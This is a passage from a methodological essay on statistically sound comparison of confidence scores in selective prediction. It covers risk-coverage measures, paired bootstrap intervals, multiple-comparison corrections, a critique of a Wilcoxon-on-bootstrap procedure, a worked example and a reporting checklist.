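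A plot of coverage against the number of runs is more informative than a single result from many runs, because some of the benefit often comes from the first few runs. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, averaging three wordings gave 60% of the NLL improvement from averaging all 15, and averaging seven gave 83%.

### Fixing the risk levels in advance

Researchers who choose the risk level after seeing the results can pick one that favours their method. If two equally good methods are compared in four independent tests, there is about a 19% chance that at least one test shows a difference at the 5% significance level. Results at different risk levels on one curve are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

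Researchers sometimes have good reasons to choose risk levels after seeing results. Wieczorek and colleagues concentrated on strict risk levels after seeing that coverage was close to its maximum at looser ones, with BEiT-3 large answering more than 98% of questions at 20% risk. They stopped at 0.5% because results below that were unstable. Both decisions are sensible, but researchers can make them using validation data, or only the baseline's curve, before they see how the new method performs on the test set.

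Methods with preset thresholds also need to be compared at the same risk. When Weng and colleagues applied their thresholds to the second benchmark, averaging detected 40.7% of unsafe inputs, while the single wording chosen for this task detected 35.6%. But averaging also raised false alarms on more of the safe inputs, 17.4% compared with 16.2%. When they made the false-alarm rates equal, averaging detected more unsafe inputs at rates of 5% and 10% but fewer at 1%.

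### Paired differences

Because two methods tested on the same cases share much of their luck, they can differ clearly even if their individual confidence intervals overlap.

A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference in C@$r$ between two methods. Each draw resamples the cases, computes C@$r$ for both methods on that same sample, each at its own best threshold, and records only the difference. If the bootstrap also resamples training runs, it should pair runs from the two methods only if they share something, such as a seed or a data split.

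Weng and colleagues used 10,000 paired draws for each pair of model and benchmark. For one model, averaging improved NLL by 0.006 over the selected single wording, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.034. Because this interval includes zero, the test results don't establish which method is better for that model. Weng and colleagues also held the chosen wordings fixed, so their intervals don't account for the chance that other labelled examples would have led to a different choice.

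Repeated random splits do not replace such an interval, because their test sets overlap heavily. Any two of Cattelan and Silva's 45,000-image test sets share about 90% of their images, so the standard deviation of a simple average such as accuracy is only about a third of what it would be across entirely new test sets. The ten splits do show how much the result depends on the images used for tuning, because any two tuning sets share only about 10% of their images.

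### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper with 13 confidence scores has 78 pairs to compare on every dataset. If all the scores were equally good, about four of these pairs would still differ at the 5% level by chance.

The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false claim across $m$ comparisons to 5%. It uses each comparison's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods are equally good. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $0.05/m$.

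Weng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Of their 14 comparisons of calibration error between averaging and the single selected wording, two favoured the single wording, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.040. Neither result is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0036. Both would remain significant under Holm's correction if the other 12 p-values are small enough, because its thresholds for the two largest p-values are 0.025 and 0.05.

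### Bootstrap samples are not new evidence

Traub and colleagues used a different procedure to check whether their rankings of 13 confidence scores were stable:

1. Draw 500 bootstrap samples from the test set.
2. Compute each score's AURC and AUGRC on every sample, averaged over the training runs (five for most datasets, two for BREEDS).
3. Rank the scores on each sample, and order them by average rank.
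4. For every pair of scores, apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 500 samples.
5. Apply the Holm correction.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. It assumes that the differences are independent. The 500 bootstrap samples are all drawn from the same test set, so they provide no more evidence than that one test set does.

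The effect on significance is large. Suppose the two scores differ by $d$ on the test set, and the standard error of this difference is $s$. The bootstrap differences are then spread around $d$ with a standard deviation of about $s$. If they are roughly normal and $d$ is small compared with $s$, the Wilcoxon test on $B$ samples gives a test statistic of about

$$z \approx \frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{3B}{\pi}}.$$

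With $B$ = 500 samples, $\sqrt{B}$ is about 22, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of only 0.075 standard errors, whereas a valid test requires 1.64. Drawing 2,000 samples would halve the 0.075 threshold, even with the same test images.

Chance alone makes two equally good scores differ by more than 0.075 standard errors about 94% of the time, and the procedure would call one of them significantly better each time. Even the strictest limit that the Holm correction sets for 156 one-sided tests requires a difference of only 0.16 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large nearly 90% of the time.

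For example, if one score beats another in 60% of the bootstrap samples, a new test set could easily reverse their order. The Wilcoxon test would still give a p-value below one in ten million.

The significance tests therefore do not support Traub and colleagues' conclusion that the rankings are stable. The tests do not affect their argument about how AURC weights confident errors, or the fact that the two measures order some scores differently on the same data. It is still uncertain whether a particular change in the top three would appear again on new images.

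Traub and colleagues also found a few cases where a score had a worse average rank than the score next to it in the ranking, although it was significantly better in the test. They explain that this can happen when one score's rank varies more than the other's, and they advise against choosing a score from the rankings alone.

The 500 samples would have been enough to estimate a rough interval for each difference, or to report how often each score performed better. A Wilcoxon test is appropriate when the paired differences are independent, for example when they come from many unrelated datasets.

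### One comparison from counts to verdict

Suppose a researcher tests an old and a new confidence score on the same 20,000 predictions, of which 12% are wrong. For each score, the researcher chooses the threshold that gives the highest coverage at a risk of 1%.

| Cases | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with both scores | 5,000 | 36 |
| Accepted only with the old score | 1,000 | 24 |
| Accepted only with the new score | 1,600 | 30 |
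| Declined with both scores | 12,400 | 2,310 |

With the old score, the model answers 6,000 cases with 60 errors, so C@1% is 30%. With the new one, it answers 6,600 with 66 errors, and C@1% is 33%. The gain is 600 cases, or three percentage points.

To judge whether this could be chance, the researcher needs to know how much one error changes coverage. Of the 1,000 cases closest to each threshold, 40 (4%) are wrong. With one more confident error, a method must therefore withhold about 1/(0.04 − 0.01), or 33, more answers to keep its risk at 1%.

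The 36 errors that the model accepts with both scores affect both coverages equally, so only the other 54 contribute to the uncertainty in the gain. A count of 54 typically varies by about its square root, 7.3, between test sets of this size, so the standard error of the gain is about 7.3 × 33, or 245 cases, which is 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, and the p-value is about 0.014.

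Without pairing, the 60 errors and the 66 errors would all count as separate sources of variation. The standard error would rise to 1.9 points, and the interval would run from −0.7 to 6.7 points. The researcher could then not rule out that the new score is worse.

If the researcher chose 1% as the main risk level beforehand, the result supports the claim that the new score gives higher coverage on this model. If 1% was chosen because it gave the best result of four risk levels, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0125 under the Holm correction, and 0.014 is slightly too high. The gain would then be promising but need to be confirmed on another test set.

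The table covers one trained network, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison on other networks and datasets before claiming that the score works better in general. The interval also reaches down to 0.6 points, and a gain that small may not justify using the new score, particularly if it needs many runs per question.

### A reporting checklist

- State whether the claim concerns the complete system or only the confidence score. For a score, include a comparison on identical predictions.
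- Name the main risk level and the main comparison before looking at test results, and say how the choice was made.
- Report accuracy at full coverage, C@$r$ at several risk levels, the oracle ceiling and the full risk-coverage curve.
- Tune every baseline for the reported measure, with the same labelled cases and a similar number of attempts.
- Give the number of training runs and of runs per question for each method, and include a comparison at equal cost.
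- Say whether thresholds come from the test set or from separate data. For preset thresholds, report the realised risk next to the coverage.
- Give the number of test cases, accepted answers and accepted errors behind each main figure.
- Report a paired interval for each main difference, and say whether it covers test cases, training runs or both.
- State how many comparisons were made and how the analysis corrects for them.
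- Publish each case's confidence score and loss for every run, so that others can compute other risk levels and paired differences.
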